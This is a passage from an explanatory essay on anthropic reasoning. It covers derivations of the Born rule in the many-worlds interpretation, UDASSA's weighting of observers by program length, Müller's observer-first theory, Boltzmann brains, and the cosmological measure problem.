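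Step 3 is the most questionable, because it assumes that a rational person doesn't care how many branches there are. Someone might prefer two happy successors to one. Wallace replies that branching happens constantly and nobody can control it, so no one could act on such a preference. He compares it to wanting to date someone whose body contains a prime number of atoms. This answer is reasonable for quantum branches, though it shows that the preference is useless rather than irrational. The answer doesn't work for programs, since a laboratory can decide exactly how many copies to run.

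The philosopher David Albert offered a deliberately absurd rival rule, under which you care more about a branch the fatter you are in it, because there is more of you there. Someone who followed it would want her winning self to overeat, to make the win count for more, but would lose that reason once she knew she had won. Her preferences would therefore reverse over time, which would violate Wallace's assumptions. But Sebens and Carroll think the ban on such reversals is wrong as it stands, because it also rules out reasonable changes in how people bet after someone duplicates them.

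### Is the argument circular?

Adlam and Barandes ask why anyone in a many-worlds universe should be rational in Wallace's sense. The usual answer, that you will probably do better, already uses probability. Some of your future selves will break every rule of good sense and still prosper. Adlam and Barandes call them "Costanza agents", after a *Seinfeld* character who succeeds by doing the opposite of what seems sensible. We can't dismiss these agents as improbable until we have shown that small squared amplitudes mean low probabilities.

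Wallace's best reply is that ordinary probability has the same gap. Standard decision theory shows that a rational person bets according to *some* set of probabilities, but it allows 99% confidence that a fair coin will land heads. Most of its advocates assume that people should match their credences to the objective chances when they know them. If many-worlds needs a similar assumption, it may be no worse than its rivals in this respect. This is only partly reassuring, because a theory with real chances at least contains the chances that the assumption refers to.

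The branches themselves may also depend on the Born rule. Decoherence makes interference tiny but never removes it completely, and physicists normally ignore tiny amplitudes because the Born rule assigns them tiny probabilities. In the second part of his *Analysis of Wallace's Proof*, Mandolesi (2018) discusses this worry and concludes that Wallace hasn't shown it would be rational to follow the Born rule.

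Defenders can answer that every science ignores small quantities when it describes large objects. Adlam and Barandes think the comparison fails. An astronomer who treats a slightly flattened planet as a perfect sphere can use Newton's theory to calculate how far off her predictions will be. Defenders of many-worlds can't calculate the error from neglecting a branch until they have explained what amplitudes have to do with what people observe.

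### The argument from not knowing your branch

Sebens and Carroll start from the moment after a measurement. The branches form almost instantly, but a thought takes tens of milliseconds. For a short time there are two versions of the experimenter in identical states, and each can wonder which branch she is on. Their main principle is that her credence about what a detector shows should depend only on the state of herself and that detector.

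To apply it to the unequal split, they divide the up branch in two by connecting extra screens. Each branch below has a squared amplitude of 1/3, and B1 and B2 differ only in their surroundings.

| Branch | Detector | Left screen | Right screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | up | diamond | club |
| A2 | up | heart | spade |
| A3 | down | heart | club |
| B1 | up | heart | club |
| B2 | up | heart | club |
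| B3 | down | diamond | spade |

A and B are two ways of wiring the screens. The argument compares what the experimenter should believe under each:

1. The detector is in the same state under both wirings, so her credence in down must be the same. A3 therefore gets the same credence as B3.
2. The left screen is also in the same state under both, so her credence in a diamond must be the same. A1 therefore gets the same credence as B3.
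3. The same reasoning about spades on the right screen shows that A2 gets the same credence as B3.
4. A1, A2 and A3 are therefore equally likely, at 1/3 each. Two of them have up, so her credence in up is 2/3. Since the screens can't affect this credence, it is 2/3 without them too.

The argument doesn't make the original two branches equally likely, because a detector's "state" includes its squared amplitudes. A screen that shows a diamond with squared amplitude 2/3 isn't in the same state as one that shows it with 1/3. Critics can say that this already assumes the Born rule, because physicists usually use that rule to justify describing part of a system in this way. Sebens and Carroll instead define a part's state by what we need to know to predict how it will evolve and to reconstruct the whole. That definition doesn't involve probability, but we still have to assume that credences should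 follow it.

Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, doubts that the experimenter is uncertain about her location, and thinks the problems with Sebens and Carroll's argument are likely to be fatal. Before she looks, the same mathematics can describe either two experimenters or one experimenter with a divided detector. Sebens and Carroll choose the first description, which implies that events in the Andromeda galaxy are constantly splitting all of us. They consider this strange but harmless.

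She may also have to decide before the measurement, when she knows everything that will happen. Suppose up and down have equal amplitudes, and a $20 bet pays $50 on down. After the measurement, each version of her will value the bet at $5 until she looks, and will wish she had taken it, so Sebens and Carroll suggest that she should. They admit that this argument works only if each version cares just about her own branch. If the versions all cared about their average wealth, the colleague's extra measurement would make the bet a bad one, because it would leave one version $30 richer and two versions $20 poorer each, a loss on average. Her choice is about how to distribute money among her successors, which is close to the philosopher Hilary Greaves's reading of the weights as degrees of caring.

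### Equal pieces and missing darts

Both arguments divide the larger branch into pieces the size of the smaller one and count the pieces. This approach has revived branch counting in an improved form. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) traces branch counting from Bryce DeWitt in 1970, through critics who discredited it, to Simon Saunders's 2021 proposal to give branches of equal amplitude equal probability. For our particle, Saunders's method would give twice as many equal pieces on the up side. *Local theories with parallel realities* (2025) notes that his method gives the Born rule exactly in the limit of infinitely many branches. *Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025) similarly tries to replace the rule with a count of universes after further natural branching.

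These proposals explain why a branch's weight is its squared amplitude, since the number of equal pieces in the branch is proportional to that square. They still need a reason to treat equal pieces as equally likely. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* calls Saunders's rule a step in the right direction but not enough.

Adlam and Barandes argue that no such reason exists. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, then 43% is a fraction, and it becomes a probability only when someone picks a marble in a way that ignores colour. We also can't infer where darts will land from the symmetry of a dartboard unless the throws are symmetrical too. In many-worlds, every branch occurs and nothing selects one, so there is no equivalent of picking a marble or throwing a dart.

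This is the objection to SSA that nobody sampled the observers, applied to physics. It is again hard to reconcile with the case of a copy that can't tell which of two identical rooms it is in.

### Several copies in one branch

Sebens and Carroll also propose a rule for cases that combine branching with ordinary copying. Each copy's weight is the squared amplitude of its branch, and, as before, the credence in being a particular copy is that copy's share of the total weight.

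In the quantum version of the coin-and-copies case, H, T1 and T2 each get a weight of 1/2, so the credence in tails is 2/3, as under SIA. If the laboratory instead starts only one copy on tails and then measures another particle with equal amplitudes, that copy splits into two branches. The weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the credence in tails is 1/2. Two versions of the person wake up on tails in both cases, but only branching divides the weight of 1/2 between them.

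In the lottery, the rule gives every winner on the computer the full weight of the winning branch, so a copy that hasn't looked at its screen should again be 99.9% confident that it has won. A rule can therefore agree with the Born rule whenever there is one observer per branch and still produce the 99.9% figure that made the trick tempting.

Sebens and Carroll distinguish branching from copying by making an exception to the principle about ignoring what happens elsewhere. They don't apply it when a change creates new copies of the experimenter in another place. If they did, her credence in being each existing copy would have to stay fixed, leaving none for the new ones. Branching also creates new copies, but they divide the original's credence, so the principle can hold without giving any copy zero. Sebens and Carroll admit that this doesn't fully justify treating the two cases differently,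 and they call their derivation provisional.

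## Weighting observers by description length

The Born rule covers only quantum branches. A more ambitious proposal applies one rule to universes, branches and copies. Under this rule, an observer-moment gets more weight if a shorter computer program can pick it out. The rule comes from the mathematics of prediction, where simpler explanations also get more weight.

### The universal distribution

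A *universal machine* is a computer that can run any program. Its programs are strings of 0s and 1s, and we can require that no program is the beginning of a longer one, so that it is always clear where a program ends. Suppose we choose each bit of the input by tossing a fair coin. The first three bits match a particular three-bit program with probability 1/8, and in general the first L bits match a particular L-bit program with probability 2^(-L).

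The *universal distribution* weights each output x by the probability that the machine produces it from random input:

weight of x = the sum of 2^(-L) over all programs that output x, where L is each program's length in bits

If one three-bit program and two five-bit programs output x, the weight of x is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16. The shortest programs usually contribute most, because each extra bit halves a program's contribution. A string of a million zeros has a fairly large weight, since a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, so its weight is around 2^(-1,000,000).

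Ray Solomonoff developed this approach, called *Solomonoff induction*, in the 1960s as a general method of prediction. You keep every program whose output begins with the data you have seen, then take a weighted average of their predictions about what comes next. This is a precise version of the idea that we should prefer simple explanations.

The choice of machine can change the weights only by a bounded factor. If a 100-bit translator lets machine A run programs written for machine B, no string's weight on A can be less than 2^(-100) times its weight on B. That factor is huge, but it is fixed, so enough data will outweigh it.

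### Programs that find an observer

Wei Dai proposed applying this distribution to observers on the Everything list in the late 1990s. Hal Finney set out the resulting theory in *Summary of UDASSA*. The name combines "universal distribution" with "absolute self-selection assumption", a version of SSA that samples from all observer-moments. Finney assumes that only information exists, so an observer-moment is a pattern that a program could output. The pattern's weight determines how likely you are to be that observer-moment.

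He suspects that most of our weight comes from programs with two parts. The first part, n bits long, computes a universe, and the second, m bits long, takes that universe as input, finds the observer-moment and prints it. An observer-moment's weight is the sum of the contributions from all the programs that output it, and a two-part program contributes 2^(-(n + m)).

Counting the length of the locator keeps trivial programs from getting too much weight. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever is very short, and it eventually prints a number that encodes your present observer-moment. If its whole weight counted towards you, you would have to conclude that you probably live in a list of numbers. Under Dai's rule this program contributes almost nothing, because a locator could find your number only by containing it. The same applies to Putnam's rock. We can label the rock's states to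 match any mind, but the labels then contain all the information about the mind, so the locator is enormous.

Finney estimated that the locator could be shorter than 1,000 bits for a universe like ours. About 300 bits can pick out a brain-sized piece of the visible universe, whereas writing out an observer-moment directly would presumably take gigabytes. If that is right, almost all of your weight comes from the world you seem to live in.

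The AI researcher Paul Christiano arrived at the same idea in 2011. In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, he applies simplicity directly to experiences, whereas people normally use it to choose between universes and then need another rule to decide who they are in one. (The title refers to the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists.) According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai commented that this had been his main approach until he gave it up for UDT, and Christiano then added a note saying that the two ideas were identical.

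The shortest program that outputs a mental state can also compute much more along the way. Christiano made this point to a reader who thought his post implied solipsism, because a mental state alone should be simpler than a world plus a pointer to that state. He argued that computing a universe from a few laws and then pointing to a brain is easier than listing the brain's contents.

The reader replied that a program might compress the mental state in a way that doesn't involve a universe, and that it isn't obvious that the thoughts of Socrates, or of a cow, contain enough information to make general relativity part of their shortest description. Carlsmith has a similar doubt, and he also questions whether the shortest program would have separate parts for the world and the locator, since it could save bits by using the same ones for both. For example, it might also use the string that encodes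 the laws of physics as coordinates, in which case we should expect to live at the place those coordinates specify.

### How many places are there to look?

A simple model shows how UDASSA relates to the older rules. Suppose a world's program is K bits long. The world has V places that are equally easy to find, and N of them contain a copy with your observer-moment. Picking out one of V places takes log2(V) bits, so each copy gets a weight of 2^(-K) × 1/V. The total for the world is:

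2^(-K) × N/V

In the coin-and-copies case, we can assume that the heads and tails worlds have equally long programs, so K makes no difference. Suppose that a locator specifies a region of space, and that there are 1,024 regions in either world. Finding any copy then takes 10 bits. The one copy in the heads world gets 1/1,024 of that world's weight, and the two copies in the tails world together get 2/1,024 of theirs, so the probability of tails is 2/3, as under SIA.

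Suppose the shortest locator finds the laboratory's list of running copies, then picks an entry. On heads the list has one entry, so picking H takes no extra bits. On tails it has two, so picking T1 or T2 takes one extra bit. V has grown along with N, so the total weight is the same for both worlds and the probability of tails is 1/2, as under SSA.

In his example of the die and the 91 copies, which he reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Dai treated V as fixed and took UDASSA to imply 91% confidence in the universe with the most copies. A reader let V grow with N and thought the confidence should be 10%, because specifying which clone you are takes another log2(90) bits, or about 6.5. Readers of *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* similarly dispute whether Solomonoff induction gives Sleeping Beauty 1/2 or 1/3.

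The model gives a more moderate answer to the Presumptuous Philosopher. If the larger universe has a trillion times as many observers because it has a trillion times as much space, N/V is unchanged and she has no reason to favour it. If the extra observers are packed into the same amount of space, N/V rises a trillionfold and she favours it as strongly as in the original thought experiment.

The doomsday argument also depends on the locator. If the locator picks people out by birth rank, finding the 100-billionth human takes about 37 bits both if humanity ends soon and if it lasts much longer, so her existence isn't evidence for either outcome. If it picks evenly from everyone who will ever live, the argument works. When Carlsmith reviewed UDASSA in 2021, he didn't know of anyone who had tried to work out what it implies about doomsday.

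Advocates of UDASSA see its lack of a reference class as an advantage. Tomasik objects in an essay on Reducing Suffering that reference classes don't correspond to anything physically real, whereas a program's length is at least a mathematical fact once the machine is fixed. But V plays the same role in N/V as the size of the reference class plays in SSA. UDASSA's supporters can't choose V, which is an improvement, but they also don't know what it is.

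### Infinite worlds and Boltzmann brains

Weighting observers by description length has its clearest advantage in infinite worlds. Carlsmith imagines that God flips a coin and creates a million identical people called Joe if it lands heads, or infinitely many if it lands tails, all in numbered rooms. Under SIA, a Joe becomes certain of tails and then can't divide his credence equally among the infinitely many rooms.

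Suppose instead that the locator gives the room number in binary, and that each digit divides the weight by three. (Carlsmith uses three symbols, 0, 1 and an end marker, so each digit reduces the weight more than it would with two.) Room 1 then gets 1/3 of the weight, rooms 2 and 3 get 1/9 each, rooms 4 to 7 get 1/27 each, and so on. These shares add up to exactly 1 over infinitely many rooms, and the first million rooms have 99.97% of it. The probability of heads therefore stays very close to 1/2. A finite total also limits how much good or harm a stranger could credibly promise, much as Yudkowsky's penalty on claims about astronomical numbers of people would.

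UDASSA can also help with *Boltzmann brains*, which are observers with false memories, formed when particles happen to fall into the right arrangement. If the universe lasts forever after the stars burn out, there could be infinitely more of these brains than ordinary observers, and someone who counts observers should expect to be one. But a Boltzmann brain takes a very long time to appear, so specifying when it appears takes a very long number, which lowers its weight. Carlsmith compares this to locating *Hamlet* in a library that holds every possible book. If there is also a copy on a pedestal at the entrance, "the book on the pedestal" is much shorter than directions to any copy on the shelves.

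This argument has a gap. A locator can find the ordinary version of you and then search the later chaos for the first match. That might take only 20 more bits, which would give the Boltzmann version about a millionth of the ordinary version's weight. This is far more than the original argument implied, though still small enough to ignore in practice. But on a different machine, the locator that searches the chaos might be the shorter one, and because the two versions have identical experiences, no observation would correct the mistake.

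### Extra weight for whoever is easiest to find

These benefits depend on giving some people more weight than others who have the same experiences. Carlsmith calls this "soul magnetism", as if God were throwing souls into the world and some bodies attracted them more strongly. Under his coding, the Joe in room 1 has 27 times the weight of the Joe in room 10.

Carlsmith uses a bet to show how strange this is. You wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking, and you don't know which room you are in. Someone offers you a bet in which you win $30 if you are in room 1 and lose $70 if you are in room 2. The coding makes room 1 three times as likely as room 2, so the bet seems to be worth $5 on average and you accept. You also accept in the other room, so your two wakings lose $40 between them every time God repeats the experiment. Carlsmith can't believe that he would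 walk out and find himself in room 1 three times out of four.

Room numbers are only an illustration, and a defender could hope that the real locator treats people more evenly. But Carlsmith sees a conflict, because the steep decline in weight keeps the totals finite and restrains the Presumptuous Philosopher, and a gentler decline would weaken both results. In an infinite world, no one can weight all observers equally and still have ordinary probabilities that add up to 1.

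Finney himself noticed the odd consequence that a large, slow brain gets more weight than a small, fast one, because it is easier to find in space and time. Thicker hardware would also add weight. Uploading to a tiny, very fast computer might reduce a person's weight so much that it would be like taking a large risk of dying. He tentatively accepted this. Christiano also accepted that being near an easily described landmark would add weight, though he doubted that even a giant black hole was simple enough to describe for this to matter much.

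A more recent critic on LessWrong points out that people could build landmarks to increase their own weight under UDASSA. If a civilisation builds the largest golden obelisk in the universe, "next to the largest obelisk" becomes a short description of where its people live, and a party they hold there will carry a lot of weight. Other civilisations would have the same incentive, so they might all waste their resources on obelisks.

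In the critic's other example, a civilisation designs a perfect world that includes uploaded copies of its citizens. The program for this world is too long to have much weight, and the civilisation can't run it because it needs infinite time. So they print the program on every available surface in their galaxy. A short program can now compute our universe, find the most common piece of text in it and run that text. Printing alone has therefore enormously increased the weight of the perfect world and its inhabitants.

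Readers suggested computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior*, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. In the critic's rough version, doubling the running time adds a penalty of only one bit. Aliens who lived six billion years after the Big Bang would have about a one-bit advantage over us, which we could offset with a slightly better obelisk. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* discusses a further worry that agents in other possible worlds could manipulate predictions based on the universal distribution.

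### Choosing a machine and finding the shortest program

The dependence on a machine is harmless when you are predicting a long series of data, but it is more serious when you ask who you are, as the case of Boltzmann brains showed. If a machine has a built-in shorthand that shortens the description of room 2 by two bits, room 2's weight quadruples, and the person in the room can't observe anything that would show this was a mistake.

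One of the reasons Dai gave for abandoning UDASSA in 2007 was that there are infinitely many universal machines, and he couldn't imagine what would justify choosing one. Christiano had no idea how to choose either, though he hoped to come across a good argument one day. The LessWrong tag page *UDASSA* emphasises that UDASSA can differ from any other sampling rule only by a factor that depends on how complicated the rule is. This limits how far UDASSA can depart from a simple rule, but a factor of a few thousand is still enough to change almost any decision.

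Even with the machine fixed, nobody can calculate the weights exactly. To add up all the programs that output a string, we would have to know which programs eventually finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this. We can only run more and more programs, and our estimate of the total rises as more of them output the string. Finney thought such approximations were good enough.

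Carlsmith disagrees, at least about observers. Suppose God flips a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 90 if it lands tails. On heads, the people's rooms are numbered from left to right with the first ten primes, their hats get larger from right to left, and pigeons on every second hat sing songs of decreasing popularity. The arrangement on tails is similar. SIA gives heads a probability of 1/10 and SSA gives it 1/2. Under UDASSA, the answer depends on whether primes, hats, pigeons or something else provides the shortest locators. When Carlsmith estimates how a medical test should change his beliefs, he is doing a small version of the ideal calculation, but when he guesses about locators, he feels he is making something up.

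He also asks why he isn't a quark. A particle should take a shorter program to locate than a person, since the laws of physics already include particles but not people. Finney considers a similar question, why you aren't a table or the number 3, and answers that we should only consider things whose nature and complexity are similar to ours. This restriction is sensible, but it amounts to choosing a reference class.

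The universal distribution also leaves out any world that a program can't compute. Dai pointed out that computation is a small part of mathematics, and he saw no reason to be sure that only computable things exist. He tried weighting structures by the length of their descriptions in set theory instead, but that required choosing a version of set theory and still left out some conceivable structures. He worried that an AI built to use UDASSA could never come to believe in something uncomputable, whatever evidence it saw.

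### Coin tosses and quantum branches

Giving simple strings more weight makes ten heads in a row only slightly more likely than a jumbled sequence such as HTTHTHHHTH. Several of Christiano's readers objected that it would favor ten heads, but the objection mostly fails. Suppose a program computes a universe and uses the next ten bits of its input to decide ten coin tosses. Each of the 1,024 possible sequences takes exactly ten extra bits to specify, so they all get the same weight from this program. Another program could make all ten coins land heads, but it would need extra instructions to interfere with those particular coins, so it adds only a little weight to ten heads. Christiano notes that Solomonoff induction has the same feature even when it isn't being used to weight observers.

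Many-worlds poses a harder problem for UDASSA. Finney realised that his 1,000-bit estimate ignored quantum branching. The universe has split so often that specifying one branch might take far more bits than describing your observer-moment completely. A program that printed the observer-moment would then be shorter than one that located it in the quantum universe, and the quantum universe would contribute almost nothing to your weight. Finney called this a serious problem but didn't want to reject many-worlds because of it.

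A newer formulation lets a short program describe a probability distribution, and the machine draws a result from it. Each branch still has a tiny weight, but a short program covers all of them, and together they can have most of the weight. Finding yourself in a branch that would take a very long time to describe is then unsurprising. This formulation is equivalent, up to a constant, to letting programs use random input as coin tosses.

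The program still has to draw branches in the right proportions. Christiano hoped that the number of ways to specify an observer-moment would match its squared amplitude, and he was willing to tentatively reject his theory if it couldn't account for the Born rule. A reader offered a reason for optimism: the total of the squared amplitudes is conserved, so a program that uses them doesn't need to recalculate it whenever a branch splits. But recalculating mainly takes time, which UDASSA doesn't penalize, and the instruction to do it might add only a few bits to the program.

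In a later post, Christiano argued only that simplicity can support the Born rule in the same way that it supports the rest of physics, which is weaker than deriving the rule from UDASSA. Randall (2014), a doctoral thesis that starts from Sleeping Beauty and Solomonoff's theory, argues that existing proofs of the rule are good enough and that an algorithmic view of probability makes their most disputed assumption harmless. It doesn't offer a new derivation.

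### Why should description length matter?

The best argument for UDASSA is that people who already use Solomonoff induction may have to accept it. Suppose Bob sees red and Sally sees blue in the same world. You can't predict which colour you will see from the probability of that world alone, so a method for predicting your observations must also assign probabilities to being Bob and being Sally. If the method weights everything else by program length, it will assign these probabilities by program length too.

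Carlsmith accepts that there may be good reasons to use Solomonoff induction in general, but he doubts that it helps with anthropics. The million Joes are equally real and have the same kind of brain, so he can't see why a person should expect to be the one whose room number is shortest in binary. The LessWrong critic adds that nobody could detect how reality fluid is distributed. If the other side of the room had very little, you could walk over and notice nothing. One reply is that the weights measure how much you care about people rather than how real they are, but this needs its own defence, because it is hard to see why someone in room 100 should matter less.

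UDASSA also leaves out anticipation. Suppose a machine copies you, and later copies the copy. UDASSA gives a weight to each of the three resulting observer-moments, but, as Dai pointed out to Christiano, it doesn't determine whether you should expect to be the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3. The theory has no links between one moment and the next, so, taken strictly, it implies that there is no such thing as becoming one of the copies.

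### Starting from the observer

The physicist Markus Müller uses the same mathematics but puts anticipation at the centre. His *Law without law* (2017) doesn't begin with a world or with laws of physics. It begins with the state of an observer and one postulate, that Solomonoff induction correctly predicts what the observer will see next. In outline, the chance of seeing y after x is:

(weight of programs whose output begins with x and then y) / (weight of programs whose output begins with x)

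This supplies the links between moments that UDASSA lacks. Once the observer has seen enough regular data, short programs that fit the data dominate the prediction, so the future will probably keep following simple laws. Müller argues that the observer will come to see what looks like an objective external world that began in a highly ordered state. Using an unproved assumption, he also derives some typical features of quantum theory, including correlations between distant particles that are stronger than classical physics allows but can't carry messages.

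Müller's 2024 talk *Information-theoretic idealism* gives an example of how a world could come out of an observer's state. If someone removed the Earth from the universe, froze it and gave it to infinitely clever scientists, the scientists could use the light arriving at its surface, its fossils and its astronomy books to build an artificial universe around it in which its future would be almost the same. In that sense, the information in the Earth already determines a plausible version of the rest of the universe. Müller thinks the same applies to smaller structures.

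In his 2026 talk *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller explains why he thinks physics needs this approach. To predict what you will see, you normally locate yourself in the world, calculate how the world will change, and read off what happens at your location. This fails if someone duplicates you, because physics can describe both copies perfectly without telling you what to expect. In one of his examples, a machine copies a woman called Freya to the left and right sides of a closed laboratory. There are then two sets of observations, and no single fact about which side she sees. Her colleague Wigner, who doesn't know about the machine, assumes there is such a fact and tries to assign it a probability.

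Müller restricts his theory to observations that someone could report and sets aside how experiences feel, which makes it more modest than Finney's claim that only information exists. Recovering known physics from one postulate would also give the theory some evidence in its favour, which UDASSA on its own does not offer.

But the postulate assumes that program length determines what anyone experiences, which is the claim Carlsmith wants explained. The choice of machine also still matters, because two reasonable machines could give someone about to be duplicated very different probabilities for a single event.

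## Very large worlds and very large stakes

Cosmologists also need a rule for weighting observers. As Bostrom's example of the background radiation showed, a theory of a universe that contains every possible observer is hard to test without a way to say which observations are common.

### Brains that form by accident

In 1895 Ignaz Robert Schütz, an assistant to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, wondered whether the order around us arose by chance. Gas in a sealed box spreads out until it reaches *thermal equilibrium*, where nothing changes on a large scale. But the atoms keep moving at random, and after long enough they will briefly fall into some orderly arrangement. Schütz thought our universe might be a similar fluctuation in a larger universe at equilibrium. Boltzmann published the idea the next year and credited him.

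Yudkowsky tells this history in *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains* (2026). The obvious objection, which he credits to Arthur Eddington in 1931, is that small fluctuations are far more common than large ones. In a box of 100 black and white atoms, each equally likely to be in the left or right half, the chance that all 100 are on the correct side for their colour is 2^(-100). The chance that a particular 50 are, with the rest anywhere, is 2^(-50), which is about a quadrillion times as large. So if we find 50 atoms sorted, we should still expect the others to be randomly arranged. Similarly, if the solar system had formed by chance, we should expect the rest of the sky to be disordered.

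The smallest fluctuation that could observe anything is probably a lone brain, so Boltzmann brains should be far more common than accidental planets or galaxies. Most would fall apart within moments.

Boltzmann brains may have enough time to form. Dark energy makes the expansion of space speed up. If it stays constant, the stars will burn out and space will settle into a cold equilibrium that lasts forever. Ordinary observers need a source of energy such as a star, so they live during a limited period, but Boltzmann brains would keep appearing. However rare they are, they would eventually outnumber ordinary observers, and some would have exactly your memories. If every observer with your evidence has the same weight, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind brought this problem into modern cosmology in 2002.

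A reader of *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains* doubted the count, because a solar system that formed by chance could last for billions of years and produce a huge number of people. But fluctuations become exponentially less likely as they get larger, and the Sun has something like 10^31 times as many atoms as a brain, so no realistic number of inhabitants could make up for the difference.

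A better hope is that physics will remove the problem. Some string theorists doubt that a space with constant dark energy can last forever. Others have argued that even if it did, it wouldn't fluctuate in a way that produces brains.

### Does an orderly experience rule them out?

Yudkowsky thinks we already have evidence against theories in which most observers are Boltzmann brains. Most such brains would experience chaos. Even among the few that saw orderly shapes on the left side of their visual field, nearly all would see chaos on the right. If these theories were true, your seeing a page of ordered letters would be an absurd coincidence.

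Someone might refuse to reason about which observer they are. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Forcing Anthropics* challenges such people to explain why they don't believe they are Boltzmann brains. In 2026 he adds that the theory that you are a Boltzmann brain also predicts that your experience will dissolve in the next few seconds, because an orderly moment in such a brain is almost never followed by another.

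*Boltzmann brains, like Doomsday, require no explaining* (2026) replies with an analogy to a footrace. Twenty people run, and the organisers will give medals either to the first ten or to everyone, with equal probability. You come third and get a medal. If you think of yourself as a random runner, the medal seems to make it twice as likely that everyone gets one as that only the first ten do. But whoever comes third gets a medal under either policy, so you have learned nothing about which one the organisers chose. Likewise, ordinary observers exist whether or not Boltzmann brains outnumber them, so finding that you are an ordinary observer is no evidence either way.

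A reader answered that you can test the theory by waiting fifteen seconds, without assuming that anyone is a random draw. If your experience hasn't dissolved by then, the reader argued, the theory made a false prediction. Someone else pointed out that you could be a Boltzmann brain with a false memory of having waited.

The test also assumes, though the reader does not admit it, that you should give equal weight to all beings with your memories. The theory implies that most of those beings will dissolve, but it follows that you should expect to dissolve only if you weight them equally. The footrace argument is an objection to equal weighting. But equal weighting is also hard to give up, because you would have to accept that nearly everyone in your exact situation is about to dissolve and still see no reason to worry.

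### Why Yudkowsky wants degrees of realness

Yudkowsky uses Boltzmann brains, which form by accident, to test attempts to explain anthropic problems without reality fluid. In *Mixed Reference*, he writes that he hasn't seen one succeed without implying that he should expect to dissolve into chaos. If talk of degrees of realness is nonsense, he can't claim that copies of him in a lawful world are more common than Boltzmann brain copies.

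In 2026 he applies the same test to more ambitious views. If every mathematical structure exists, orderly observer-moments are a tiny minority of all observer-moments. The same is true if every physical object runs every computation, as Putnam's rock seems to. He counts our orderly experience as evidence against any view that makes it hard to explain why some observer-moments have more weight than others. (UDASSA does offer an explanation, since a Boltzmann brain usually takes longer to locate.)

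This argument depends on the claim that accidental copies outnumber lawful ones. If the equilibrium doesn't last long enough to produce many brains, we can count everyone equally and still conclude that we are ordinary observers. The argument is harder to escape for people who believe every mathematical structure exists, because no discovery about dark energy would help them.

### Theories that undermine their own evidence

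The physicist Sean Carroll has a different reason for rejecting these theories. We accept a cosmological theory because of what we remember about telescopes, experiments and physics. If the theory implies that nearly everyone with those memories is a Boltzmann brain, then the memories are probably accidents and not evidence about the universe, so we have no reason to believe the theory. Carroll calls this *cognitive instability*, and he thinks we should give very little credence to theories that lead to it.

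Unlike the argument from orderly experience, Carroll's argument also covers Boltzmann brains whose experiences are exactly like ours. It shows why nobody could be confident in the theory for long, but not that the theory is false. Similarly, if you receive a letter stating that a monkey typed it at random, you can't trust the letter as evidence for this, though a monkey may well have typed it.

Carroll and Adam Elga, who defended 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem, disagree about whether believing in Boltzmann brains is unstable in this way. In *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, Pittard questions another common assumption, that we need to worry only if the evidence gives us reason to have significant credence that we are Boltzmann brains.

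### Acting as if you weren't one

Another reply is that we should consider only the cases where our decisions make a difference. A Boltzmann brain will dissolve whatever it decides, but acting as if you were one would be harmful if you aren't. On this view, you should save for retirement and look both ways before crossing the road, even if most beings with your memories are Boltzmann brains.

Some people conclude that you shouldn't *believe* you are a Boltzmann brain either, because the belief can't help you. A critic compared this to believing you will win the lottery because the belief would be useful, which wouldn't make you win. The usefulness of a belief also can't explain why we see an orderly world.

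The reply may fail even as advice about action. Suppose you could spend the next second planning dinner or reflecting peacefully on mortality. Planning dinner helps the ordinary versions of you, while reflecting might slightly benefit the versions that are Boltzmann brains about to dissolve. If you decide for all of them, count them equally, and the Boltzmann brains are 10^1000 times more numerous, you should probably reflect on mortality. To avoid this conclusion, you have to give Boltzmann brains less weight or say that their last moments don't matter.

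### Infinitely many of everything

It may not make sense to say that one group outnumbers another in an infinite universe. If there are infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains, we may be able to pair them off so that nobody is left over. Carroll gives the example of infinitely many universes in which George W. Bush became president in 2000 and infinitely many in which Al Gore did. We could try to find out which result is more common by calculating the proportion in a finite collection and seeing how it changes as we add more universes, but the answer depends on the order in which we add them.

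We can see this with whole numbers. In the usual order, half of them are even:

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, ...

Now let each odd number be followed by two even ones:

1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, 5, 10, 12, ...

Every whole number still appears exactly once, but as the list gets longer, the proportion of even numbers approaches 2/3. Other orders can give any proportion we like.

The same thing happens with people. If everyone in an even-numbered room is happy and everyone in an odd-numbered room is miserable, half the people seem to be happy. We could make that two-thirds by moving people between rooms, without changing how anyone feels. Adding up the happiness doesn't help, because infinitely many happy lives plus one more is still the same infinity. Someone who counts everyone equally and looks only at totals would have to conclude that saving a life makes no difference.

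### Cut-offs and the youngness paradox

Cosmologists call their version of this the *measure problem*. It usually comes up with *eternal inflation*, the idea that space has been expanding extremely fast and will always continue to do so somewhere. A universe like ours can form where the rapid expansion ends, while continued expansion elsewhere makes room for more universes. This process produces infinitely many universes of each possible type, so we can't tell by counting them which type an observer should expect to see.

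Ordering observers by time gives a terrible answer, though it seems about as natural as listing the whole numbers from smallest to largest. In this method, we count the observers who exist before some date, which physicists call a *cut-off*, and work out the proportions. We then repeat this with later and later dates.

To see why, consider a toy model in which the rate at which new universes form doubles every hour. Observers appear after ten hours in half of the universes (the fast ones) and after twenty hours in the other half (the slow ones). To contain observers by the cut-off, a fast universe must have formed at least ten hours earlier, but a slow one at least twenty hours earlier, when the rate was 2^10 times lower. So there are 1,024 times as many fast universes with observers as slow ones, however late we put the cut-off.

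Growth is vastly faster in eternal inflation. Observers in universes 13 billion years old would enormously outnumber observers in universes as old as ours, 13.8 billion years. This is called the *youngness paradox*. The most common observers like us would be "Boltzmann babies", which form by accident in a very young, hot universe. Physicists therefore reject this cut-off.

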